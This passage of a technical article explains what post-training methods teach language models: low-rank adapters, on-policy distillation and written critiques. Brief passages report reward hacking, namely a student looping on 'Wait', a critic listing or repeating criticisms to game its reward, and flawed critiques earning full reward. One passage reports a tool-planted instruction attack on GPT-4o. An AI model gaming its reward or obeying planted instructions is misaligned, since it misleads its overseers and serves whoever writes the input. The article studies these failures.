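Millidge's observation has support from older work. *Agent Q* (2024) reports that fine-tuning on filtered samples tends to do worse than standard reinforcement learning, particularly in reasoning. But *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) found the opposite when the goal was to shorten a model's reasoning without losing accuracy. Fine-tuning on the model's own filtered solutions took fewer updates than a reinforcement learning baseline, and each update used about half the time and memory. This comparison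 can't show that the relevance of the bits matters more than their number, because both methods learn from the same grades.

### How small can the update be?

If training has to absorb only a few bits, it shouldn't need to change billions of weights independently. Researchers can test this with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For each weight matrix W, the model uses

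W + γBA

where B and A are two thin matrices and γ is a fixed scaling factor. The rank is the number of columns in B, which is also the number of rows in A. A full matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million weights. At rank 1, B is a single column and A a single row, so the adapter trains only 8,192 numbers for that matrix.

Thinking Machines compared adapters of different ranks with full fine-tuning on MATH, a set of competition problems, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. On Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-1 adapter has about 3 million parameters, less than 0.04% of the model. Under reinforcement learning, it reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within experimental noise. In supervised training on larger datasets, low-rank adapters kept up with full fine-tuning at first but then fell behind, and those with lower ranks fell behind sooner.

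Schulman had predicted the reinforcement learning result from the bit count. The MATH run produced at most 320,000 bits of grades, while a rank-1 adapter can store about 6 million bits at 2 bits per parameter. Because the adapter could store far more than the grades contained, the experiment couldn't show how many of the bits in the grades the model needed.

Morris and colleagues trained much smaller adapters. Their method, TinyLoRA, first finds the main directions in which each weight matrix acts on its input. It then combines these directions using fixed random matrices and trains only a few numbers that set the strength of each combination. Many layers can share the same numbers, so an adapter can have as few as one trainable parameter.

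Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 76% on GSM8K. Training 13 parameters with GRPO raised it to 91%, and 120 parameters raised it to 95%. Supervised fine-tuning reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, and it worked best with at least a million. Llama models generally needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance.

The GSM8K gain from 76% to 91% is hard to interpret. Under a different test setup in the same work, the same model scored 88.2% with no training, so much of the gain may reflect the format of the answers. Morris and colleagues also note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

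Their results on harder problems are more convincing. They trained the same model on 8,523 of the hardest problems in a larger training set and averaged its scores on six mathematics benchmarks, including GSM8K. The average was 40.3% before training, 50.1% after training 13 parameters, 53.2% after training 196, and 55.2% after training all 7.6 billion, so training 13 parameters produced about two-thirds of the full gain.

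### What adapter size measures

Thirteen 16-bit parameters take up 208 bits. Given the original model and the fixed random matrices, those bits specify everything that the training changed. The GSM8K run produced 90,000 grades of at most one bit each, so the grades could have carried over 400 times as much information as the adapter can hold. The one-bit limit was no obstacle here, because the improvement took so few bits to describe.

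Morris and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes denser use of its updates than supervised fine-tuning does. However, their comparison changes both the training method and the source of the text. The supervised runs learned from worked solutions in the dataset, while the reinforcement learning runs used the model's own text. A small adapter may have struggled to imitate someone else's writing style, whether or not training used a reward. Fine-tuning the same adapters on the model's own correct solutions would distinguish between the two explanations.

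Small adapters can also learn a lot from supervised training. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained a rank-1 adapter for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. The adapter raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 23% to 50%, while full fine-tuning raised it to 60%. Across three benchmarks, the adapter achieved 73% to 90% of the gain from full fine-tuning, though its parameter count was less than 0.03% of the model's.

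Gernitis used the three rewards described above to test whether denser rewards need larger adapters, as they should if they put more information into the model. A rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning for all three, and Gernitis concludes that the amount of information in the reward does not determine the adapter size. But the runs were too short to settle this. A rank-1 adapter on that model has about a million parameters, which can store about 2 million bits. Each run produced at most 2.5 million tokens, so even a reward that supplied one bit per token would barely have filled the adapter.

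The best evidence against a special link between tiny updates and sparse rewards comes from *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026). They first trained a 4-billion-parameter model with pass-or-fail rewards and a fairly large adapter. This model then gave token-by-token guidance to a copy with a TinyLoRA adapter, on the copy's own rollouts. The small adapter kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. In mathematics, it earned about 10% more reward during training than a tiny adapter that learned directly from pass-or-fail rewards, so the dense signal worked better even when the model could store very little.

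Zhu and colleagues wanted small updates because a model can't memorise many training problems in a few bits, so most of its accuracy must carry over to new problems of the same kind. For an update of C bits trained on m problems, their formula limits the loss in accuracy to roughly

√(C × ln 2 / 2m)

With about 450,000 problems, this part of the limit came to 7 or 8 percentage points. That implies an update of roughly 5,000 to 8,000 bits, or at most about a kilobyte.

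So the adapter size needed seems to depend mostly on how close the original model already is to the desired behaviour. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge needed for GSM8K and only had to change its style, for instance by giving longer answers. This would also explain why larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get most of the benefit. The explanation fits Millidge's account of reinforcement learning as a small, targeted change to a capable model, but it also applies to supervised training.

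### Doesn't a long gradient carry more than one bit?

An update is a vector with billions of entries, computed from thousands of tokens, and it contains more than one bit of information. Some people objected to Schulman's argument on these grounds, but his proof shows that the rest comes from the policy and its random sampling and contains no information about the grader.

If a coin toss replaced the grader, the gradients would be just as long and detailed, but a plain policy-gradient update would be zero on average.

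One bit of feedback can have a large effect. Suppose a developer has two trained models, one with a pass rate of 20% and the other with 90%, and doesn't know which is which. One bit is enough to identify the better model, whose weights already contain nearly all the information that makes it good. Similarly, a grade can strengthen a useful habit that a model acquired in pretraining, which can improve its answers to thousands of other prompts.

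Binary rewards therefore provide very little information for the amount of text the model has to generate. A capable model can still improve a lot from them, because it may be only a few hundred bits away from a much higher pass rate. But they provide almost no information on problems the model almost never solves. A thousand failed programs all receive a reward of zero, even if every one of them crashed with an error message that named the faulty line.

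## What does distillation from a teacher supply that a grade does not?

A teacher model can assess every token of a student's rollout, whether or not the rollout passes. A batch of programs that all fail can therefore still provide a detailed training signal, if the teacher is better at programming than the student.

### Learning from the teacher's transcripts

In off-policy distillation, the teacher writes solutions to a large set of problems, and the student learns to predict them token by token through ordinary supervised fine-tuning. A developer with access to the teacher's probabilities can also train the student to match the teacher's full next-token distribution at each position.

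When a model is fine-tuned on a teacher's solutions, later gains take more data than early ones. In Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025), Qwen3-8B-Base reached 60% on AIME 2024 after fine-tuning on 400,000 prompts with solutions from a larger reasoning model. Extrapolating the trend suggested that reaching 70% would take about 2 million prompts.

The weakness of this method is that the student practises only on text the teacher wrote. Suppose that at each token the student has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a mistake the teacher would never make. It will probably make one within 700 tokens, and almost certainly within 10,000. From then on, the student is continuing a text unlike any in its training data, which makes further mistakes more likely. The teacher's transcripts contain no examples of how to recover, because the teacher never got into that position.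 Thinking Machines Lab compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a novice gets into.

### Scoring the student's own tokens

On-policy distillation uses the student's rollouts instead. One training step works as follows:

1. The student samples a rollout, exactly as in reinforcement learning.
2. The teacher processes the finished text in a single pass, without writing anything. This gives the probability that the teacher would have assigned to each token, given the prompt and the student's earlier tokens.
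3. The algorithm computes a separate advantage for each token: log π_teacher(token) − log π_student(token).
4. A policy-gradient update uses these advantages in place of the ones GRPO computes from grades.

Suppose a student has to work out 2 + 3 × 4. It wrongly adds first and writes "5 × 4", which is three tokens. The probabilities below are invented, and the logarithms are in base 2.

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage from the teacher | Advantage from GRPO if 2 of 8 rollouts pass |
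| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.05 | −3.32 | −0.25 |
| × | 0.60 | 0.90 | +0.58 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.98 | +0.04 | −0.25 |

GRPO penalises all three tokens equally. The teacher's scores penalise only the "5", where the student made its mistake, because the other two tokens are sensible continuations of that mistake. Thinking Machines Lab found the same pattern in a real rollout about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student treated the question as pure arithmetic and didn't account for the ice melting. The teacher's heaviest penalties fell on the tokens that began the misleading phrases. The wrong final answer received no penalty because it was predictable from the preceding text.

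The advantage, averaged over the student's possible next tokens, is the negative of the KL divergence of the student from the teacher. If the student's only other option at the first position was "2", with a probability of 0.50 against the teacher's 0.95, the advantage of that token would have been +0.93. The average of −3.32 and +0.93 is about −1.2, so the divergence is 1.2 bits, which training pushes toward zero. This direction of the divergence, known as reverse KL, mainly penalizes the student for writing things the teacher would not, and puts less pressure on it to reproduce everything the teacher might write.

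A score for the sampled token shows that "5" was a poor choice, but not which token would have been better. Comparing the teacher's and student's probabilities over the whole vocabulary shows both. DeepSeek uses the full comparison because, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), scoring only the sampled token gives noisy gradients and often makes training unstable. In smaller experiments, *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports that scoring the sampled token worked about as well as comparing probabilities over the student's 4, 16 or 64 most likely tokens.

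Training on the student's own text also helps to preserve its other skills. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) compares this approach, called on-policy distillation, with fine-tuning on the teachers' transcripts, using a 1.7-billion-parameter student and 8-billion-parameter teachers. On one set of agent tasks, fine-tuning recovered 99.3% of the teachers' skill, against 73.3% for on-policy distillation. But the fine-tuned student lost 14.8 points on tasks outside the training domain, while the student trained on its own text lost 3.3.

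The blogger nrehiew, in *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens*, reports a small experiment in which the choice of teacher mattered surprisingly little. The task was to fix a bug without rewriting the rest of the function. One teacher, trained with supervised fine-tuning, rewrote far too much code on unfamiliar kinds of bug and became worse at general programming. The other, trained with reinforcement learning, had neither problem. Students distilled on-policy from the two teachers were almost equally good at minimal edits, and both forgot only a little.

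### The cost of copying a strategy

Thinking Machines Lab measured the benefit of scoring every token by training the same base model in two ways. It first trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning for 70 steps. It then used the resulting model as the teacher for a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B-Base. The copy matched the teacher's AIME score in fewer than 10 steps, which Thinking Machines Lab describes as 7 to 10 times fewer.

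It estimated that distillation used 50 to 100 times less compute, because each step also needed less. Distillation could use shorter rollouts. A rollout that stops before the final answer usually fails a pass-or-fail test, but a teacher can still score every token up to the cut-off. Distillation could also use smaller batches, because scores for individual tokens make the gradient less noisy.

Since the teacher and student had the same size and starting point, the teacher's only advantage was what it had learned from grades. The comparison measures the compute needed to learn a strategy that reinforcement learning had already found. A developer without that teacher would have to run the 70 steps of reinforcement learning first, and distillation would add to the total compute. Thinking Machines Lab makes the same point, arguing that reinforcement learning uses most of its compute for search,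 trying variations on what the model already does until some of them work. Distillation, it says, skips the search and the intermediate strategies.

The Qwen team at Alibaba had published a larger comparison in *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Both methods started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which had already been through off-policy distillation.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 problems solved in 64 attempts | GPU hours |
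| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off-policy distillation only | 55.0% | 42.8% | 90.0% | not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 55.5% | 90.0% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 93.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation produced a better model with a tenth of the GPU hours, but those 1,800 hours cover only the student's training. The Qwen team used much larger models as teachers, with 32 billion or 235 billion parameters, and had already trained them with reinforcement learning. Some of the student's extra accuracy presumably came from the teachers' size. The 1,800-hour figure is the right one to use for a company that already has such a teacher and wants a small model.

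The Qwen team also concluded that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, widened the range of problems the student could solve at all. The evidence is thin, because AIME has only 30 problems a year and the rise from 90.0% to 93.3% is one problem. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) reports evidence against this conclusion. In most of its runs, distillation changed the share of problems that a student could solve at least once in many attempts by about 10 percentage points or less. On every benchmark, the distilled student solved a smaller share of problems in one attempt than the original student could solve in many. On-policy distillation seems to share this limit with reinforcement learning, since both train on text that the student already has some chance of writing.

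### Training on a single prompt

Thinking Machines Lab repeated its mathematics experiment with just one problem, which asked for the limit of an expression containing cube roots. After 5,120 attempts at it (256 per step for 20 steps), the student came close to the teacher's accuracy on AIME 2024.

Fu, He and colleagues (2026) studied why this works in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II*. Their student had 1.5 billion parameters, and their teacher was a version of the same model after reinforcement learning. At step 300, average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks was 68.5% after training on one problem and 69.8% after training on about 17,000. By step 1,000 the gap had grown, with accuracies of 68.4% and 72.1%.

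A problem that the student never solved during the run worked about as well as one it solved nearly every time. In a further test, Fu and colleagues removed the problem. They gave the student an empty message followed by the marker that opens its reasoning, and let it generate text freely. Final accuracy was within about a point of the accuracy reached by training on the real problems.

Their explanation is that on-policy distillation learns from partial solutions, and thousands of attempts at one problem produce many kinds of them. They sorted the partial solutions from the full run into 200 clusters, using the teacher's internal representation of each. Attempts at a single problem covered 71.5% of the clusters. Attempts at sixteen problems on different subjects covered 98.9%, and training on those problems matched the accuracy of training on the full dataset.

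Over 1,000 steps of training on a single problem, distillation improved accuracy more than twice as much as GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The student soon solved the problem on almost every attempt, so GRPO's groups contained identical grades, which produce no update.

### What "O(N) bits" means

Thinking Machines Lab writes that reinforcement learning teaches O(1) bits per episode and distillation teaches O(N), where N is the number of tokens. As rollouts get longer, the number of bits stays fixed for reinforcement learning but grows in proportion to length for distillation.

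The O(N) figure is best read as an upper bound, because a score carries very little information where the teacher and student already agree, as they nearly do on the "4" in the worked example. A 10,000-token rollout has 10,000 scores, but a large share of them may be close to zero.

The bits are also about a different thing. A grade carries information about the grading rule R. The teacher's scores come from the teacher T, and the grader never runs. If we hold the student fixed, R can influence the scores only through whatever the teacher learned about it earlier. The data processing inequality, which Schulman used for the one-bit bound, then gives

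I(scores; R) ≤ I(T; R)

Scoring more tokens can't give the student more information about the task than the teacher has. The teacher passes on its errors in as much detail as what it gets right. The empty-prompt experiment is an extreme case, because the teacher supplied many bits even though there was no task for them to describe.

More bits of supervision don't guarantee faster learning. Fu and colleagues tracked the average gap between the student's and teacher's log-probabilities. Whether they trained on one problem or 17,000, the student closed 78% to 84% of the gap between steps 30 and 300, and each update closed a smaller share of the remaining gap. They conclude that the student has far more supervision than it can absorb. Step counts also depend on the learning rate, so their hundreds of steps don't contradict the 10 steps at Thinking Machines Lab.

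### When a better teacher doesn't help

Distillation can fail even when the teacher scores well above the student. Li and colleagues identify two conditions for success, the first being that teacher and student reason in similar ways. They trained separate copies of a 1.7-billion-parameter base model with two teachers of roughly equal ability. One teacher was a 4-billion-parameter base model after GRPO, and the other was Qwen3-4B with its reasoning mode off. The GRPO teacher's most likely tokens overlapped more with its student's at the start, and that student ended up clearly better. The other student later reached a similar overlap with its teacher, but it remained less accurate.

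The second condition is that the teacher has learned something the student has not. Li and colleagues tried two teachers for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The first, a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had made in the same way, produced no improvement. The second was a copy of the student after further reinforcement learning. It was slightly weaker than the first teacher, yet the student closed more than 80% of the performance gap between itself and this second teacher.

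A follow-up experiment reversed the roles, with the reinforcement-learned model as the student and its own earlier version as the teacher. The student lost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning. It fell to the same level when the teacher was the 7-billion-parameter model, even though that model scored higher than the student. The two teachers had learned from the same data and preferred nearly the same tokens, so the student learned the same behavior from both. This is strong evidence that a teacher's benchmark score poorly predicts what a student will learn from it.

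The teacher's scores also become less reliable in long rollouts, as the student's text drifts from anything the teacher would write. The scores are useful only if the teacher's probabilities are sensible in the middle of someone else's text. Li and colleagues cut off long student rollouts at various points and let the teacher finish them. After 1,000 tokens of the student's work, the teacher was 37 percentage points more accurate than the student. After 16,000 tokens, its lead was 2 points. Training worked best with rollouts limited to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens. With limits of 10,000 and 15,000, it became unstable late in the run. In the 15,000-token runs, the instability began at the ends of the rollouts and spread to earlier tokens.

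Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a low divergence always means text to which the teacher assigns high probability, but such text can still be bad. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which the blogger jianyuh summarises, describes a student that gets stuck repeating "Wait". After several repetitions, another "Wait" is a very predictable next word, so the teacher's scores can reward the loop.

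*Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) tests distillation on problems the student fails, where a grade is uninformative. Training only on these problems did not improve accuracy and often reduced it, even as the student moved closer to the teacher. The worked example shows how this can happen. Once the student has written "5 ×", the teacher gives a higher probability to completing the wrong calculation than to correcting it.

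This result is hard to reconcile with Fu and colleagues' success on a problem the student never solved. Their teacher was derived directly from the student, which may have made its scores more reliable on the student's mistakes. Either way, a signal on every token of a failed rollout does not guarantee progress.

Researchers also disagree about how to predict failure. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the strongest teacher was the least effective, and the best predictor of success was whether a teacher's scores separated correct rollouts from incorrect ones. But the 7-billion-parameter teacher that failed for Li and colleagues separated correct and incorrect rollouts slightly better than the teacher that succeeded. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) describes runs that stall while the student still differs a lot from the teacher, so a student can stop learning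 even when the teacher has more to offer.

Li and colleagues found two partial remedies. Fine-tuning the student on 200,000 of the teacher's solutions before distillation made it behave more like the teacher and raised its final accuracy. Using prompts from the teacher's training also helped but made the student's outputs less varied, so the researchers suggest mixing in other prompts.

### Use in released models

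On-policy distillation is now common in training open-weight models. It began largely as a way to make small models cheaply. The Qwen team used it for six of its smaller Qwen3 models. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), the technical report on a model built to run on users' devices, places it between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

In 2026, several developers used distillation to combine skills in large models. For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek trained more than ten specialists in areas such as mathematics and programming, then distilled them all into one student. This replaced the stage in which earlier DeepSeek models learned many tasks together by reinforcement learning. The specialists still learned their own fields from grades, using GRPO, before distillation combined their skills.

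Other developers follow a similar plan. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists and *Motif 3* (2026) describes seven, and neither model uses grades in its final distillation stage. Xiaomi applied the method to its 309-billion-parameter MiMo-V2-Flash, and *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that Xiaomi's version can also add the advantages from final grades to the teachers' scores. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) explains that NVIDIA ran two rounds for its largest Nemotron 3 model, and that some of the second-round teachers started from the first-round student.

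*GLM-5* (2026) describes using distillation to recover skills the model lost during training. The developers trained it on reasoning, agent tasks and general skills in turn, and each stage eroded some of what it had learned before. In a final stage, they used the model's own earlier checkpoints as teachers. This stage needs only one rollout per prompt because there is no group average to calculate.

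Most of these teachers are closely related to the student, which fits the findings of Li and colleagues. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA even started the student and its teachers from the same checkpoint, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). *MOPD* (2026), which covers Xiaomi's method, reports that replacing a 30-billion-parameter student's mathematics teacher with a stronger model of different origin made training unstable, and that one version collapsed at around step 18.

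### Where does the best model find a teacher?

The Qwen team could distil its smaller models from its flagships, but the flagships had to go through the full four-stage process, including reinforcement learning. The developer of the strongest model has no stronger one to distil from. Specialist models help, because the best model overall can still learn from one that is better at a single subject. But someone has to train the specialist first, and on new problems that training faces the same shortage of information as any other run that relies on grades.

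*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tries to do without a stronger teacher. It guides an 8-billion-parameter student using the difference between two 4-billion-parameter models, such as one model before and after reinforcement learning. Searching with a small model takes less compute, but the guidance can only reflect what that model found.

People are the other source of expertise. An expert can write a full solution for the model to imitate, but if the task takes a person an hour and a half, each demonstration takes at least that long to produce. The demonstrations are also off-policy, so they have the weakness described above. On-policy distillation from a person isn't possible, because nobody can state a probability for each of 10,000 tokens. But an expert who looks at a failed attempt can often explain in a sentence or two what went wrong.

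## What does a written critique add, and when does it mislead?

A critique can distinguish between failures that get the same grade. *More Than a Score* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reader who likes fantasy and adventure novels. One recommendation system suggests books on finance and another suggests novels the reader has already finished. Both get the same low score, although the first needs to change genre and the second needs to find new titles in the same genre.

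### Where text feedback comes from

| Source | Cost | Reliability | Available when the model is in use? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compilers and unit tests | Usually seconds of computing | Accurate about what happened, less so about why | Yes, if the model can run code |
| Model judges | At least one extra model call per rollout | Depends on the judge and the task | Yes, unless the judge needs the correct answer |
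| Annotators | Minutes or hours of skilled work | Good within their expertise | Rarely |
| Users | Almost nothing for the developer | Mixed, and many users never explain a complaint | Only after the first answer |

A compiler's error message describes a real event, but a model can still misidentify the cause. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) add in their survey, *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, that many tools produce terse messages or mix up different kinds of error. Unit tests can also mislead when their expected outputs are wrong, as about 5% were in *X-Coder* (2026), which trains models on synthetic programming problems.

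Model judges can comment on essays and proofs as well as code. However, a model that critiques its own work tends to miss what it missed when writing. Tayal and colleagues report that models trained as critics do better. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) found that a critic that was no longer being trained became less useful as the model it was critiquing improved.

Annotators are too slow to comment on every rollout. At five minutes each, critiquing DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts would take about 440,000 hours, or more than 200 years of full-time work. Developers can instead ask experts to write rubrics, which are lists of requirements that a model judge can apply to any number of rollouts.

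Chen and colleagues train their recommendation system with a simulated user instead of real users' comments. A language model uses a customer's past ratings and reviews to predict how that customer would review the suggested item. The system then uses the predicted review to revise its suggestion. The researchers remove the simulator after training. Simulated feedback is immediate and easy to obtain, but it may differ from what the customer would write.

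### A program that crashes

Suppose a model writes a 100-line program with one faulty line. Before any feedback, each line is equally likely to be the faulty one and has 16 equally plausible repairs, so there are 1,600 possible repairs.

| Feedback | Example | Information | Repairs left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict | Fail | At most 1 bit | 1,600 |
| Error message | Division by zero at line 73 | Up to 6.6 bits about the location | 16 |
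| Critique | The list can be empty, so line 73 divides by zero. Return 0 in that case. | Up to 4 more bits about the repair | 1 |
| Full solution | The corrected program | Everything, including details that don't matter | 1 |

The 6.6 bits are log₂ 100, and the 4 bits are log₂ 16. Both are upper limits. If the model already suspected only the four lines that contain a division, the line number would carry 2 bits.

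The line that crashes may not be the line at fault. If a program crashes at line 73 because line 12 emptied a list by mistake, the error message correctly reports where the program crashed but not what caused it. A good critique would trace the problem back to line 12, while a poor one would suggest a patch for line 73 that hides the mistake.

The full solution contains far more text than the critique, but most of it repeats lines that the model had already written correctly.

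### Why a long critique may carry little information

The critique in the table is about 20 tokens long. Twenty tokens drawn freely from a vocabulary of 100,000 could carry about 330 bits, but this critique supplies only 10.6 bits about the repair. A politer version with 100 tokens would supply no more. Much of the wording in a critique is predictable, and a critique may also repeat itself or include information the model already has. Like a teacher's scores, a critique can't contain more information about the task than its author has.

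*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained critics to match critiques written by people. When the reward measured how many of the human points a critic covered, the critic learned to list many criticisms, and its benchmark results got worse. A later version of the reward also accounted for irrelevant points, but after extended training the critic began repeating identical criticisms.

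A critique also helps only if the model can interpret it. A grade can train a network that starts with random weights, but an error message helps only a model that can already connect "line 73" with a place in its program and "division by zero" with ways to prevent it. Consistent with this, Hübotter and colleagues found that their method of learning from feedback produced larger gains in larger models.

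### Ways of using feedback

Tayal and colleagues sort methods by whether language defines the task before the model starts, guides the model while it works, or changes its weights during training. A coding agent may use all three. A bug report sets its goal, error messages guide its repeated attempts at a fix, and developers later train the model on a record of which attempts worked. Feedback Descent, which revises a piece of text using written comparisons, leaves the weights unchanged.

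Training methods differ in how much of a critique's wording they keep. Some show the model the whole critique, though adding feedback to the conversation does not by itself improve first attempts. Others use the critique only to choose which rollouts to train on, to score each step, or to produce a preference between two outputs. More compressed feedback is easier to use at scale but omits the reasons behind the judgment.

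### What makes feedback useful for training?

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, tested several training signals on the same task, writing small interactive web applications. They started with a 124-billion-parameter model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning. For each request, they prepared a rubric of required behaviours, such as a panel opening when the user clicks a button, and a language model checked the code against it.

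Their graded reward is 0 for an invalid format or broken source code and 0.1 for an application that would fail when run. Any other application gets

0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − P)

where P is the total penalty for unmet requirements, capped just below 1.

The judge also identifies the code that probably caused each problem, and training uses this to weight the tokens. In a rollout with a negative advantage, tokens directly involved in a fault get a weight of 3, and tokens in related code get 1.5. With an advantage of −0.25, each faulty token therefore receives −0.75, each related token −0.375 and every other token −0.25. In a rollout with a positive advantage, code with no diagnosed fault gets a weight of 1.2, while the faulty code keeps a weight of 1.

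| Training signal | Average pass rate |
| --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.85% |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 27.00% |
| Graded reward | 33.00% |
| Graded reward, with faulty code penalised in every rollout | 37.00% |
| Graded reward, with the weights described above | 41.25% |

The pass-or-fail reward barely helped, probably because few applications met every requirement and the rollouts in most groups therefore got identical grades. Replacing it with a more detailed numerical score added 6 points, and locating the faults added another 8.25. Penalising faulty code even in the better rollouts worked less well. A rollout can contain faults and still be the best in its group, and Jin, Chen and colleagues argue that the extra penalties can cancel the training signal that favours it.

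These results support using a critique to assign credit, but the policy never received the critique during training, only a reward and a set of weights. The comparison also lacks a version that gives the same weights to randomly chosen code, so some of the final gain could come from larger updates rather than accurate diagnosis. Despite the overall gain, the pass rate on applications in the "tools" category fell from 31.6% to 24.1%.

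More detailed feedback doesn't always help. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) reports experiments in which a 120-billion-parameter model learned to write code for graphics processors by self-distillation, where the model acts as its own teacher. Average performance was 26.3% when the teacher was given feedback from running the code and 30.4% when it wasn't. Results varied widely between the three pairs of runs, but the version with feedback did worse in every pair. The task already provided a continuous score, which may have left little for the feedback to add.

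### Mistaken critiques

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much the quality of a critique matters. A 14-billion-parameter model answered questions, a 3.8-billion-parameter model critiqued the answers, and the larger model revised them. The table shows how often at least one of four final answers was correct on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

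| Critique used | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 74.75% | 72.33% |
| Written for each answer | 77.27% | 84.64% |
| Best critique, reused for all four answers | 80.30% | 85.98% |
| Random critique, reused | 72.22% | 83.01% |
| Worst critique, reused | 68.18% | 81.58% |

The "best" critiques had turned a wrong answer into a right one, where such a critique existed, and the "worst" had done the reverse. On GPQA, the worst critiques lowered the model's score by 6.6 points compared with no critique. Random critiques also lowered it by 2.5 points, presumably because most had been written for a different answer. The difference suggests that bad advice caused about 4 points of the loss from the worst critiques. On IFEval, even the worst critiques helped, perhaps because any request to revise makes the model recheck the instructions.

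Jin, Li and colleagues train on a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique passes a separate check for relevance and usefulness. The trained model's accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7%. On held-out GPQA questions, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% but ended at 39.3%. The method is meant for tasks that are too hard for a weak supervisor to grade, yet filtering the critiques requires a way to check whether the revised answer is correct.

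Training a better critic has its own problems. *Critique-RL* (2025) found that rewarding a critic for corrections made it more aggressive, which increased the risk of turning correct answers into wrong ones. Rewarding it for judging answers correctly is also unreliable. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) notes that random guessing gives the right verdict half the time, so critiques with faulty reasoning often earn full reward.

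A model can also learn to obey critiques even when they are wrong, which makes it vulnerable to anyone who can write the feedback. Tayal and colleagues cite an attack on the older GPT-4o that planted instructions through its tools and succeeded 96.7% of the time.

### Leaked answers and irrelevant examples

A correct critique can still teach a model the wrong lesson. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) compares three kinds of feedback on a mathematics solution: a statement that it is wrong, the same statement with the correct answer, and a step-by-step evaluation. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so revealing the correct answer provides about 10 bits of information if all are equally likely. This is more than a right-or-wrong verdict provides, but the model can use it by copying the number.

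In *LANPO*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a model the correct answer to each training problem while it generated rollouts. Its training accuracy rose quickly, but its test accuracy was no better than with GRPO.

Feedback from other problems avoids this leak but may be irrelevant. When Li, Wang and colleagues used correct solutions to other problems as examples, the model often answered directly without using them. Training with these examples again did no better than GRPO, even when they came from similar problems. Providing such examples at test time to a model trained with ordinary GRPO lowered its average accuracy from 42.8% to 39.6%.

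### Language for exploration and numbers for optimisation

LANPO, short for Language-And-Numerical Policy Optimization, is a method designed to avoid both problems. Language influences which rollouts the model produces, and a numerical reward determines how training changes the weights. One cycle works as follows:

1. The model attempts problems and summarises its attempts as general principles and common mistakes. The summaries go into a store.
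2. For some later rollouts, the prompt includes text from the store. This can be the model's own earlier attempt at the same problem, which it critiques without learning whether the attempt was correct. It can also be lessons from closely related problems.
3. The remaining rollouts start from the problem alone, so the model continues to practise answering without help.
4. A grader scores every rollout, and a GRPO-style update trains the model on the scores.

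The model first learns to write summaries and use feedback through brief supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 examples. The written feedback contains no answer key, and bad advice does less harm because a rollout that follows it to a wrong answer gets a low reward.

The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks. "With help" means the model revises its own first attempt or, for the version trained on related lessons, retrieves lessons from the store.

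| Training | 7B model, first attempt | 7B, with help | 14B model, first attempt | 14B, with help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 42.8% | 44.1% | 62.3% | – |
| LANPO, own earlier attempts | 44.3% | 45.8% | 64.0% | 67.8% |
| LANPO, related lessons | 44.7% | 47.4% | 64.9% | 63.9% |
| LANPO, both | 44.1% | 45.1% | 62.9% | 65.6% |

Used separately, the two kinds of feedback improved first attempts by 1.5 to 2.6 points, but their gains did not add together when they were combined. The largest improvements required help at test time, and revising answers also improved GRPO's results. When both methods allowed revision, LANPO outperformed GRPO by 1.7 points on the 7-billion-parameter model.

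The comparison used the same number of training steps, but each LANPO step takes more computing because of longer prompts and extra summaries. The 44.3% result also came from the best of three settings for how often to include feedback. The relevance filter did not improve first attempts: the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 45.6% without it and 44.7% when it kept only closely related problems. The filter helped only when the model also retrieved lessons at test time.

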